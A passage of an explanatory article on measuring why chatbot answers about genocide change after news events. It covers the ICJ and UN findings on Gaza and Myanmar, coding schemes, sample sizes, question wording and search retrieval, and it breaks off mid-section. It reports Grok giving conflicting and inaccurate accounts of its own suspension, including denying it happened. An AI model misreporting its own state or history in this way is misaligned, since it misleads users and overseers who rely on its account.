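# Separating web retrieval from model updates when chatbot answers about genocide change after news events

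## Chatbot answers about genocide and the rulings they report

A chatbot is a program that answers written questions by running a language model, a statistical system that continues text. Its answer to the same question can change over time. Sometimes the answer changes because the program searches the web and finds news, such as a court ruling from that morning. Other changes come from the company that runs the chatbot, which may have replaced the model or rewritten the instructions sent with every question. These changes look alike to users, who see only the answer. Telling them apart requires measurement, which is unusually hard for questions about genocide because courts and United Nations bodies have issued several major findings since 2024, companies have revised their models many times over the same period, and people disagree bitterly over what a chatbot should say.

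### One question, followed through a chatbot

Suppose that a user types "Is Israel committing genocide in Gaza?" into ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a similar product.

The operator, the company that runs the product, puts a block of text called the system prompt before the user's question, and the model receives both. The system prompt often contains the current date and rules on tone and format, and sometimes instructions on how to handle disputed political subjects. Users rarely see it, and the operator can rewrite it in minutes without changing the model.

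The user's own text comes next, and its wording matters a good deal. "Is Israel committing genocide?" calls for a verdict, while "Has any court found that Israel is committing genocide?" calls for a report of court rulings. The same input also includes earlier messages in the conversation and, in some products, stored notes about the user.

The product may also search the web. In web retrieval, the software sends a query to a search engine and copies passages from the results into the model's input, along with the question. Not every question triggers a search, and searches a day apart can return different pages.

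All of this text goes to the model, whose response depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. For a given input, the weights determine the probability of every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). They stay fixed while the chatbot is answering. They also hold whatever the model retains from its training data, which ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, so a later ruling can reach the answer only through the input.

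The software then draws a word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete, so the same input can give different answers. If three in ten answers to this question contain a flat "yes", a person who asks once before a ruling and once after it has a 42% chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) of getting a "yes" in only one of the two answers, even if nothing in the system has changed.

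Users see the final output of this process, sometimes with links to web pages, and sometimes after a separate filter has cut or replaced the text. They usually can't see the system prompt or tell exactly which version of the weights produced the answer.

A lasting change in the answers, as opposed to random variation, has four possible causes. The software may have retrieved new web pages. The company may have trained the model on newer data that includes the news. The operator may have changed the system prompt. Or the company may have changed the weights for reasons unrelated to the news, such as making the model more or less guarded on political questions. The second and fourth causes both change the weights, and a new model release often combines them. They are still worth distinguishing because newer data adds facts, while retraining for caution or tone changes how the model treats facts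 it already had.

### What genocide means in law

The legal definition comes from the Genocide Convention of 1948. Article II lists five acts: killing members of a group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, deliberately subjecting the group to living conditions meant to destroy it physically, imposing measures to prevent births, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. An act on this list is genocide only if the perpetrator commits it "with the intent to destroy, in whole or in part", a national, ethnic, racial or religious group (wording from the law firm Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case*, 2026).

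Most disputes over whether an event is genocide are about intent, so people who accept the same death toll can still disagree about whether the term applies. Investigators can count the dead and compare satellite images of a village before and after an attack. Showing what a state meant to achieve is much harder, because governments seldom write down a plan to destroy a people and usually say they were doing something else, such as fighting insurgents or driving a population out.

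The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, has made genocidal intent hard to prove. It requires "fully conclusive" evidence, and when judges infer intent from conduct, the intent to destroy must be the only reasonable inference. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), considers this standard indistinguishable in practice from the criminal courts' proof beyond reasonable doubt.

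Two older cases show how the requirements work. In 2007 the judges found that the killing of Bosniak men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995 was genocide. As Akin recounts, they could not attribute it to Serbia and held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent it and to cooperate in punishing it. In 2015 they dismissed Croatia's claim against Serbia. According to ABC News' *Myanmar is the first state found responsible for genocide* (2026), they accepted that acts of the kind listed in the Convention had taken place but found no genocidal intent.

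### The ICJ order of January 2024

South Africa brought its case against Israel on 29 December 2023, alleging breaches of the Convention in Gaza. Israel's military operation there followed the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas and other armed groups killed more than 1,200 people in Israel and abducted some 240. Because a full judgment takes years, South Africa also asked for provisional measures, which are orders to protect the rights in dispute until the judges decide the case. Its first of nine requests was that Israel immediately suspend its military operations. Israel asked the judges to reject the request and remove the case from the Court's list.

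In *South Africa v. Israel* (2024), its order of 26 January 2024, the International Court of Justice explained that at this stage the Genocide Convention had only to appear, prima facie, to give it jurisdiction, and that it did not need to be definitively satisfied of this. The Court ordered Israel to take measures to prevent the acts South Africa had named, which the American Society of International Law (ASIL) lists as killing, bodily or mental harm, destructive conditions of life and measures against births. The Court did not order Israel to suspend its operations. Provisional measures bind the state that receives them, but the order did not find that Israel had violated the Convention. The Court's *Summary of the Order of 26 January 2024* (2024) includes "Court not deciding merits" among the headings of Judge Bhandari's declaration.

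The public argument since then has been over the word "plausible". The Swedish aid organisation Diakonia quotes paragraph 54, where the judges concluded that "at least some of the rights claimed by South Africa" were plausible. Many people took this to mean that genocide was plausible. The British magazine The Critic names the American broadcaster NPR, the UN Special Rapporteur Francesca Albanese and the MP Apsana Begum among those who did.

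Joan Donoghue, who had presided over the Court when it made the order and had since retired, corrected this reading in an April 2024 interview. The BBC's *Former head of ICJ explains ruling on genocide case against Israel* reports her explanation that the judges had found that Palestinians had a plausible right to be protected from genocide, and had accepted that South Africa could present the claim. They had also stressed the risk of irreparable harm to that right. The Jerusalem Post's *Former ICJ President clarifies court's ruling on South Africa's case against Israel* quotes her as saying of the Court, "It did not decide that the claim of genocide was plausible".

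Israel's conduct had some bearing on the plausibility finding, though lawyers can argue about how much. Palestinians, like any group that the Convention protects, have a right not to suffer genocide whatever Israel does. If plausibility concerned only the existence of that right, the judges would hardly have needed to look at the facts. According to Diakonia's account, they considered the collapse of the healthcare system, reports of famine and dehumanising remarks by senior Israeli officials before they reached their conclusion. Another heading in Bhandari's declaration reads "Relevance of conduct for plausibility finding". Even so, an answer that the ICJ "found genocide plausible" repeats a statement that the presiding judge has publicly called wrong.

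Although the order was narrow, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called the Court's willingness to discuss the genocide charge at all a "mark of shame", according to ABC News.

### The UN Commission's report of September 2025

On 16 September 2025, a different kind of UN body concluded, in a long legal analysis of Israel's conduct in Gaza, that Israeli authorities and security forces had committed genocide since October 2023 and were continuing to commit it. The body was the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on the Occupied Palestinian Territory, including East Jerusalem, and Israel, a panel of three experts that works under a mandate from the UN Human Rights Council.

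The Commission found four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention, all except the forcible transfer of children. It held that an intent to destroy the Palestinians in Gaza was the only reasonable inference from Israeli leaders' statements and the pattern of military and official conduct. It also concluded that President Isaac Herzog, Netanyahu and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant had incited genocide. Israel's foreign ministry rejected the report as distorted and false and called for the Commission's abolition.

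The Commission is not a court, its conclusions do not bind states, and it does not speak for the United Nations as a whole. UN inquiries of this kind also tend to require only reasonable grounds for a conclusion, which is a lower standard of proof than the ICJ's. So the commissioners and the ICJ judges could both use the "only reasonable inference" formula and still differ in how sure they had to be.

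Courts can later give weight to such reports. Milanovic notes that the ICJ judges in the Myanmar case were somewhat cautious about the findings of an earlier UN fact-finding mission because it used a "reasonable grounds to believe" standard, but they judged its methods rigorous and its work on the whole more credible than similar sources in previous cases. Navi Pillay, who chaired the Commission on Gaza when it published its report, sat as a judge ad hoc in the Myanmar case and voted with the majority.

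### The Myanmar judgment of November 2026

The Gambia sued Myanmar in November 2019 over the army's "clearance operations" against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in northern Rakhine State. The 2017 campaign drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. On 19 November 2026 the ICJ's president, Yuji Iwasawa, announced that Myanmar "has committed genocide against the Rohingya group in northern Rakhine state", as quoted in CBS News' *Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya, U.N. top court rules* (2026). The vote was nine to six, and it was the first time the Court had held a state responsible for committing genocide.

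The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) devotes a large share of its text, paragraphs 373 to 468, to intent. The last 25 of those paragraphs consider whether anything else explains what Myanmar did. Myanmar said it was fighting insurgents. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide keyed to the paragraphs of the judgment, the judges accepted that an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, had attacked police and army posts. But fighting insurgents did not account for the execution of men and boys, the rapes, the attacks on fleeing families or the burning of villages. The judges also accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 dead.

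The majority weighed these facts together with older ones, such as long-standing discrimination and hate speech sponsored by Myanmar's military, and decided that only an intent to destroy a substantial part of the group could explain them all. They added that genocidal intent need not be a state's only aim, so proof of a military objective does not by itself defeat the charge. A rival explanation succeeds only if it reasonably accounts for the evidence without any intent to destroy the group.

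Myanmar's refusal to cooperate also mattered. Akin notes that the judges allowed themselves to draw inferences more freely where Myanmar controlled the relevant information or had shut investigators out, without formally lowering the standard of proof.

The Gambia had alleged four of the five listed acts, and the judges found three: killing, serious harm and measures against births. They did not find it proved that Myanmar had imposed living conditions capable of killing a substantial part of the group over time. They also rejected, by fourteen votes to one, the claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide.

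The six dissenting judges did not doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed grave abuses, but they objected to the inference of genocidal intent. They argued that forced displacement and collective punishment each reasonably explained the evidence, so intent to destroy was not the only reasonable explanation. In Akin's summary, they also accused the majority of diluting the threshold by accumulating contextual material. Outside the Court, Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany make a related complaint in *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), warning that the new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. But the criminologist Mark Kersten says in *Myanmar Genocide Ruling Challenges Israel's Defence of Its War in Gaza* (2026), "The standard did not change." Milanovic likewise reads the judgment as reaffirming the old standard of proof. The dissent is compatible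 with that reading, since judges can agree on a standard and disagree about whether the evidence meets it.

The judgment is final and Myanmar cannot appeal, as Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) points out. AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reports that Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment". The judgment establishes that Myanmar is responsible as a state but does not determine whether any commander is guilty. Outlook India's *Rohingya Genocide Verdict* explains that the judgment binds only The Gambia and Myanmar under Article 59 of the Court's Statute. Judges in later cases may still find its reasoning persuasive.

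### Where South Africa's case against Israel stands

The judges made no finding about Israel in the Myanmar judgment, as the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian stressed. JNS's *World Court rules Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya* reports that Israel rejected South Africa's allegations in a March 2026 filing, maintaining that its campaign targeted Hamas and other armed groups. It also gives the new deadlines, which are 22 November 2027 for South Africa's written reply and 22 May 2029 for Israel's response. The Court can schedule hearings only after that, and a ruling could take months or years more.

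Commentators have already applied the ICJ's Myanmar judgment to South Africa's pending case against Israel. In The New Arab's *What Myanmar genocide ruling at ICJ means for Israel-Gaza case*, the lawyer Diana Buttu argues that the judgment strengthens South Africa's case, and that the evidence of intent is clearer for Israel than it was for Myanmar. Mann (2026), in *After Myanmar*, thinks the case against Israel is now considerably stronger in formal legal terms, but that politics may make the judges more cautious when they decide it.

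The facts in Gaza differ from those in Myanmar in ways that could make a finding of genocide more or less likely. Milanovic observes that most of the people killed in Myanmar were already in the army's power, whereas most deaths in Gaza came from hostilities, in which the laws of war permit some attacks. The judges held that a killing can count as an act of genocide even if those laws permitted it, but its lawfulness may still bear on the attacker's intent. Restrictions on food, water and fuel are also far more prominent in the argument over Gaza, and they fall under the count on living conditions, which The Gambia failed to prove. Akin seems right to conclude that the judgment cannot be used to predict the pending cases.

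### Reporting a ruling and adopting it

Each of these decisions changed what a chatbot can truthfully report. The sentence "A UN commission has concluded that Israel is committing genocide in Gaza" was false on 15 September 2025 and became true the next day, whether or not the commissioners were right. "The ICJ has held a state responsible for committing genocide" became true on 19 November 2026. "The ICJ has ruled that Israel committed genocide" remains false after all three decisions, and on the present timetable it cannot become true before the middle of 2029.

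A chatbot's answer may contain an attributed finding, which tells the user who has called an event genocide without adding the chatbot's own judgment, or an own-voice verdict, in which the chatbot itself says that the event is or is not genocide. A new ruling gives the chatbot a new finding to attribute, but the chatbot doesn't have to adopt it, just as a historian can report a court's decision accurately and think it mistaken.

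How closely a chatbot's own answers about genocide follow the rulings it reports depends partly on choices that companies make. If an operator uses the system prompt to instruct the model to follow final judgments of international courts, the answer the chatbot gives in its own voice on the Rohingya might change in November 2026, while its answer on Gaza should stay the same. If the operator instead forbids verdicts on disputed atrocities, neither answer should change, although both could include a new sentence reporting the news.

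Actual answers may not follow this pattern so neatly. A search about Gaza in the days after the Myanmar judgment could return pages that discuss both cases, several of them arguing that the ruling hurts Israel's defence. Those pages could shift an own-voice answer about Gaza even though there was no new finding about Gaza to report. The answer could also shift because the operator had rewritten the system prompt that same week or had switched the product to a new model.

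## What counts as a changed answer

Before looking for the cause of a change, researchers need a rule for deciding whether the chatbot's answer changed at all. The rule has to separate the chatbot's verdict from the facts it reports. Otherwise, two people can read the same pair of answers about Gaza and disagree about whether anything changed, because the chatbot mentions a new UN report only in the later answer but calls the legal question open in both.

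### Five codes for an answer

A researcher can sort answers to "Is this genocide?" into five groups. The examples in the table are invented.

| Code | What the answer contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Own-voice verdict: genocide | The chatbot asserts that the event is genocide | "Yes, this is genocide." |
| Own-voice verdict: not genocide | The chatbot asserts that the event is not genocide | "No. Many civilians have died, but this is not genocide." |
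| Attributed finding only | The answer reports who has called the event genocide, and who disputes it, and stops there | "A UN commission has concluded that it is. Israel rejects this." |
| Undecided in law | The answer concludes that the question is open, because no court has ruled or because the proof of intent falls short | "Cases are pending, and no court has decided." |
| Refusal | The answer has no content on the question | "I can't discuss this topic." |

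Answers often fit several codes, so the codes need an order of priority. A verdict in the chatbot's own voice takes priority over everything else in the answer. Without a verdict, a conclusion that the question is open takes priority over the findings usually listed before it. Refusal applies only when no other code does, so an answer that declines to take sides but lists who has called the event genocide is coded as an attributed finding. A bare "yes" counts as a verdict in reply to a request for one, and as an attributed finding in reply to a question about rulings.

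Hedged answers are harder to classify. "This is probably genocide" takes a side and can reasonably count as a verdict, whereas "this could be genocide" is compatible with either side. Other researchers may draw the line elsewhere, which does little harm if they draw it before seeing the answers and apply the same line to the answers from both dates.

The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *'Reliable' Al Jazeera Is Top Source for OpenAI and Google-Powered AI News* quotes ChatGPT as replying that "the evidence is strong and increases over time" and that there was "serious cause to believe that genocide could be occurring". ChatGPT added that no binding court had conclusively decided the matter. Under the scheme, this answer counts as "undecided in law", because "could be" doesn't assert that genocide is occurring and the answer ends by noting that there is no binding judgment. The Free Beacon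 instead read it as concluding that genocide was likely. A researcher can add a note that the answer leans towards genocide without classifying it as a verdict.

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, gave another borderline answer in August 2025. TRT World, a Turkish broadcaster, quotes it as concluding, "War crimes likely, but not proven genocide." The words "my view" come just before, so this is clearly presented as Grok's own position. But "not proven" is weaker than "not", and the answer adds that debate persists, so it too belongs under "undecided in law".

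A separate checklist records each factual claim in the answer and whether it is true on that day. Grok's answer included the claim that the ICJ had noted a "plausible" risk, which repeats the common misreading of the January 2024 order. The claim is a factual error however the answer is coded.

Keeping two records, the checklist and the code, allows for answers that update their facts without changing their verdict. Suppose ChatGPT had given the answer above on 15 September 2025 and again two days later, adding that a UN commission had now found genocide in Gaza. The checklist would gain an item, but the sentence about binding courts would still be true and the code would still be "undecided in law". In November 2026, an answer about the Rohingya could change from "the case is pending" to "the ICJ has held Myanmar responsible for genocide". Its code would also change, from "undecided in law"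 to "attributed finding only", though the chatbot would still have offered no verdict of its own.

The verdict rate is the share of answers to a repeated question in which the chatbot says, in its own voice, that the events are genocide. Its denominator should include refusals. If they are left out, a chatbot that only refuses less often can seem to have changed its verdict.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports the share of answers that take a position separately from the average position. This matters when few answers take a position, as in its comparison of two Grok releases on abortion. With a simulated user who presented as strongly liberal, Grok 3 took a position in only 2 of 50 first replies in February 2026, and those two averaged 9.50 on the study's scale. Grok 4.3 took one in 17 of 50 in July, averaging 4.71. Two answers are hardly enough to support the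 reversal these averages suggest. By the third turn of the conversation, Grok 3 was taking positions more often, with 28 averaging 9.18, against 15 averaging 3.93 for Grok 4.3, so the difference in stance was probably real.

### Two screenshots

People usually present a changed answer as a pair of screenshots, one from before the news and one from after. Suppose the share of a chatbot's answers that call an event genocide really has risen, from 40% to 55%. A single pair will show a change towards "genocide" 33% of the time (0.60 × 0.55) and no change 49% of the time. Even though the shift is large, the pair will show a change in the wrong direction 18% of the time (0.40 × 0.45). The pairs that circulate online are also a biased sample, because people rarely post two screenshots that match.

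Developers who use a model directly, without the consumer product, can often reduce this randomness. A setting called temperature controls how freely the software picks less probable tokens, and at temperature zero it always picks the most probable one. The same input should then give the same answer every time, but answers can still differ. Computers round off after each arithmetic step, so the result can depend slightly on the order of the steps, which on a busy server can vary with the number of other requests. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is picked, and the rest of the answer then continues from different text.

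Even a perfectly repeatable answer shows only how a model responds to one wording of the question. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven models invented legal scenarios, some of them about genocide, and checked whether swapping the two countries changed the analysis. They ran the models at temperature zero and scored each pair of answers for inconsistency on a scale from 0 to 15. For comparison, they also reworded only the opening sentence, without swapping the countries. Rewording alone produced substantial inconsistency, and swapping the countries added only 1.24 points.

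Temperature zero also hides the verdict rate. A model that gives a verdict in 45% of ordinary answers may never give one at temperature zero, then give one every time after a slight change in probabilities.

### How many answers are enough

The remedy for random variation is to ask the same question many times on each date. In an invented example, a researcher finds a verdict rate of 40% before a ruling and 55% after it. The usual test divides the difference by its standard error, which measures how far such a difference typically strays through chance alone:

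z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, p is the rate with both dates pooled (0.475) and n is the number of answers per date. By convention, researchers treat a z above 1.96 as a real difference, because chance alone produces a value that far from zero, in either direction, in only 5% of comparisons.

With 50 answers per date, the standard error of the change is about 10 percentage points and z is about 1.5. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about 13% of the time, so the researcher can't rule out chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 34. With 200 answers per date and the same two percentages, z is about 3.0 and the interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a rise of 25.

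It is better to choose the number in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 40% to 55%, the researcher needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² = 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0225 ≈ 170

answers per date. The 1.96 sets the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detection. With 50 answers per date the chance of detection is only about one in three, so a failure to find a change would mean very little. Smaller shifts cost much more: a rise from 40% to 47.5% requires about 680 answers per date.

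These calculations assume that each answer is an independent draw from a fresh conversation. They also assume that the question is the same on both dates, which can be hard to guarantee.

### How wording moves the answer

The questions people ask about genocide change with the news. Before September 2025, a user might have asked whether Israel was committing genocide in Gaza. A week after the UN Commission's report, the same user might ask why Israel was committing genocide, or whether the UN had been unfair to Israel. Both later questions contain an assumption. A company that compared its users' conversations from before and after the report could find a large shift in answers even if the chatbot's response to any given question had not changed.

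Experiments in *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) give an idea of the size of such effects. The researchers tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Seven were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights, and the other three were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They wrote pairs of questions with the same meaning in the vocabulary of opposing camps, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They wrote further questions that assumed opposing premises, such as that migrants put pressure on public services or that they contribute to economic growth. They asked each question five times, both as multiple choice and as a request for a short text, and placed the answers on a five-point scale.

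Changing a question's vocabulary moved the average answer by 0.74 points towards the side whose terms it used, and changing the premise moved it by 1.14 points. Vocabulary mattered most for Gaza, at 1.10 points, compared with 0.28 for immigration. Among the open-weight models, changing the vocabulary reversed which side the answer supported in 16.9% of pairs. The three closed models averaged 4.2%, though on multiple-choice questions GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%.

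Political terms are rarely exact synonyms, as Macmillan-Scott and her co-authors acknowledge, so some of this movement may be a reasonable response to a different question. Even so, someone tracking answers over time can mistake a change in the question's wording between two dates for a change in the chatbot.

Information about the user has a similar effect. When the researchers added a short biography that called the user liberal or conservative, the two sets of answers differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. Products that store notes about their users can give the model the same kind of information without notice, so repeated tests need accounts with no history.

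Some answers are harder to change than others. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, with three paraphrases of every question. They then added opposing arguments, reversed the question or translated it. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the stance stayed the same under every method. No method changed any model's answer that Palestinians are oppressed, but a single paraphrase reversed the answer of OpenAI's o3-mini on which side is justified in the conflict. None of the 24 questions asked about genocide, so the stability of answers about genocide has to be measured separately.

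Even questions that researchers write to be neutral can be slanted. Many studies insert a phrase for the topic into a template such as "What is your opinion on X?" In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) compared 2,700 templated questions with 2,700 that a language model wrote to imitate real users. He put both sets to GPT 5.4 mini and had three other models score the answers from −2 to +2. On neutral questions, the scores for the two sets differed by 0.42 points on average. Answers to the templated questions were 0.48 points from neutral and answers to the model-written ones 0.07, largely because the inserted phrases were slanted. For instance, "The Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" already implies a judgment.

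Templates and more natural questions gave almost the same result when users asked neutral questions about Israel and Palestine to get information or an opinion. The results differed when the question took the Palestinian side. Requests for information then moved the answers 1.06 points in that direction with templates and 0.29 with the more natural questions. A study of how far a chatbot shifts toward a pro-Palestinian user's view could therefore report a figure more than three times as large if it used templates instead of more natural questions.

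Chalkidis also found that people struggle to tell requests for information from requests for opinion. He classed "Thoughts on Israel's actions in Gaza?" as a request for opinion, but annotators tended to read questions like it as requests for information. "Is this genocide?" has the same ambiguity. One chatbot may treat it as a question about rulings and another as a question about its own view, and a new ruling could change how a chatbot interprets the question.

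A researcher can deal with most of this by writing the questions before the news event and not changing them afterwards. Ten wordings with 17 answers each give the 170 answers the example requires, provided that each wording appears equally often on both dates. Some questions should clearly ask for a verdict and others for a report of rulings, with separate results for each type. If the verdict rate rises under one wording and falls under the other nine, the average will hide that difference. Repeating the ten wordings more often makes the result for them more precise, but testing whether it holds for the questions other people ask requires more wordings.

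### Errors in the coding

Another language model usually codes the answers, because there are hundreds for each date. Its mistakes affect the result in two different ways.

Coding mistakes that occur equally often on both dates shrink the measured change. If the coder recognises 90% of genocide verdicts and mistakes 10% of other answers for verdicts, true rates of 40% and 55% come out as 42% and 54%. The measured rise is then 12 points instead of 15, and the researcher needs nearly 270 answers per date instead of 170 to detect it.

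Coding mistakes that become more common after the news create a false difference. Suppose the true verdict rate stays at 40%, but after a ruling, half of the other answers, or 30% of the total, begin to report it. If the coder mistakes half of those reports for verdicts, the measured rate rises from 40% to 55%. This is the same shift as in the worked example, although the chatbot's verdicts have not changed. Collecting more answers would only make the false result look more certain. The mistake is easy to make because "the ICJ has held Myanmar responsible for genocide" contains nearly every word of a verdict.

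Published checks on model coders have produced varied results. Alali and colleagues compared 60 randomly chosen labels with human judgment and found 58 correct (97%), though with so small a sample the true figure could be as low as 89%. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three models as coders and took the median score. Any two coders agreed on which side an answer took in 70% to 78% of cases for open-weight models, but in only 40% to 58% for the closed models Claude, GPT and Gemini, the families behind the best-known consumer products. The human check covered 200 answers, all from open-weight models, and the human and median scores fell on the same side in 80.5% of cases.

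Chalkidis's three coders agreed less often on the answers to natural questions, perhaps partly because those answers were more hedged. He observes that hedged answers are harder to place on a scale.

The researcher can easily store all the answers, shuffle those from both dates together and have one fixed version of the coding model label them in a single run, so that a change in the coding model isn't mistaken for a change in the chatbot. Abboud and colleagues hid the country names from their coders and found that the scores hardly changed. Hiding dates works less well for answers that mention a new ruling, because the ruling reveals the date. For those answers in particular, people should check a sample from each date by hand and report the errors for the two dates separately.

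### Grok in August 2025

On 11 August 2025, X suspended the account Grok uses to reply to users. Users cited by Gizmodo (2025) said the suspension lasted less than half an hour. The New Arab's *Grok suspended on X over posts accusing Israel of Gaza genocide* (2025) reports that shortly before the suspension, Grok had called the war in Gaza a genocide in replies to several users. After the account returned, Grok gave the "not proven" answer to a user who asked whether there was a genocide in Gaza. Arab News' *xAI temporarily suspends Grok after Gaza genocide remarks* (2025) also reports that Grok had revised its position.

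The scheme codes the earlier replies as "own-voice verdict: genocide" and the later one as "undecided in law". Grok had therefore withdrawn a verdict, in that one answer at least, but had not adopted the opposite one. Most of the public argument was about the suspension, but its cause is a separate question from why the answers differed.

AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* reports that Grok attributed its bluntness on Gaza to a July update, which it said had loosened its filters. Grok added that the bluntness had triggered hate speech flags and that xAI had since adjusted its settings. But according to The New Arab, Grok had already called the war a genocide in March, so the July update can't have been necessary for that verdict. Gizmodo collected three conflicting accounts of the suspension that Grok gave other users, including a denial that it had been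 suspended, though Gizmodo could not verify the screenshots of the one about genocide.

A more basic reason to set such accounts aside is that a model has no access to its earlier weights, to system prompts the operator has since replaced, or to the decisions of X's moderators. Unless someone puts that information into its input, a model asked why it changed will compose a plausible explanation, as it would for any other question. The explanation may draw on what users are already posting about the episode or on the accusation in the question, and it may happen to be true. But Grok would produce an equally fluent explanation if nothing had changed, so the explanation can't help anyone decide whether something did.

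Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and added that Grok did not know why it had happened. He was right about that, and he could have found out the real reason. But he had an interest in downplaying the episode, and his remark does not explain why Grok's answer about genocide was different. X gave no official reason for the suspension, and its press team did not immediately respond to The Hill.

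Chance could plausibly explain the change. If Grok's verdict rate had been 50% all week, a quarter of all pairs of answers would have been a verdict followed by a non-verdict, and many people were asking. The reports contain signs of such variation after the suspension. When the restored account explained its absence, it described its claim of genocide as "substantiated by ICJ findings, UN experts, Amnesty International" and others, which comes close to repeating the verdict. The same restored account gave the "not proven" answer to a different question. Differences in question wording and random sampling could together account for everything the journalists saw. Neither TRT World nor AFP had repeated answers to one fixed question from before the suspension, so nobody can say whether the verdict rate fell.

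An edit to the system prompt could also explain the change. xAI had altered Grok's political answers this way only a month earlier, according to The Decoder's account of tests by the New York Times. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces the Grok 4 prompt, which had a line about subjective political questions that demand a certain format or a partisan reply. It allowed Grok to ignore the demand and take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Such an instruction could plausibly turn a "yes" into an answer that ends with "debate persists".

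Outsiders can check for some changes to a system prompt. After an unauthorised edit in May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site that records the date of every change. The published history includes some edits, such as one from mid-July, linked by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that told Grok to base its responses on "independent analysis". But xAI updated the history by hand, and it had gaps. In the same month, Willison noticed that it was missing a sentence xAI had blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts.

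None of the reports by AFP, TRT World and Gizmodo cites an entry in that record for 11 or 12 August, so the prompt-edit account remains unconfirmed. A dated entry with new instructions on Gaza or on disputed political questions would make that account much stronger. The absence of an entry would be weak evidence against it, since xAI had already used at least one instruction that it never published.

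## Web retrieval and how to isolate its effect

Web retrieval could also explain a change like Grok's, as could chance or a hidden prompt edit. A chatbot that searches the web can find different pages on different days and answer differently as a result, even if the company has changed nothing. Outsiders can test this cause more directly than the others because they can switch search off, often make it compulsory, and save the pages a chatbot found to use again later.

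### From the question to the answer

Suppose that, on the morning after the Myanmar judgment, a user asks whether Israel is committing genocide in Gaza. The model first generates either an answer or a request to search. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for developers, lists recent events among the subjects that lead Claude to search, and established facts among those that don't. A question about genocide in Gaza could fit either category. An operator can use the system prompt to make searches more or less frequent without changing the model's weights. Adding "after yesterday's ruling" to the question would probably make a search more likely too.

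The search engine then needs a query. In the simplest setup, which Microsoft offers on its Azure cloud service, the model passes on the user's own words. Reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before they answer, can write several queries and refine them as results come in. A search for "ICJ genocide ruling Israel" is likely to return court reports, while "is Gaza a genocide" is likely to return more opinion pages. Because the model samples the query like any other output, the query can differ between two runs a minute apart. It can also be surprising, as when Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's views on the conflict.

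The query goes to an index, a search company's stored copy of the web. Publishers constantly add, edit and delete pages, and some block the programs that collect pages for AI companies. Different chatbots can also use different indexes. The Azure version of OpenAI's search tool uses Bing, Microsoft's search engine. There is some evidence that the index affects the answers. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, asked search engines and chatbots neutral questions before the 2024 US election. Microsoft's Copilot, which had live web access, mentioned a mix of political issues that closely resembled Bing's. But that part of the study included only 77 answers from two chatbots, and the other chatbot, ChatGPT, had no web access, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

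Next, the search engine ranks the matching pages, and the software keeps only the top few. Search companies can change their ranking formulas without telling anyone. Results can also vary by location, because developers can request results for a particular country or city.

The software often passes extracts to the model because whole pages may not fit in its input or would cost too much. OpenAI lets developers choose a low, medium or high amount of text from the results. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude writes and runs a short program that filters the results before they enter its input. The choice of extract can matter a great deal for legal rulings. An extract from an article on the January 2024 order might include the word "plausible" but leave out what the judges had found plausible.

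Finally, the model composes an answer from the question, the system prompt and the extracts. Sampling is still random, so the same extracts can produce a verdict in one run and a list of attributed findings in the next.

Among these steps, the model's weights affect the decision to search, usually the query, sometimes the filtering and always the answer. A model update can therefore change which pages a chatbot finds even if the web has not changed. So if a chatbot cites different pages after a ruling, that alone does not show that changes to the web caused the difference.

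### The Stanford news audit

Retrieval is easiest to study with factual questions, because the researcher knows the right answer. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on same-day news from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day they had a model write 25 multiple-choice questions, each with five options, from the articles of each of six BBC regional services. This gave 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers. They queried the chatbots through the companies' APIs, the interfaces developers use to send text to a model, with each company's own search tool switched on.

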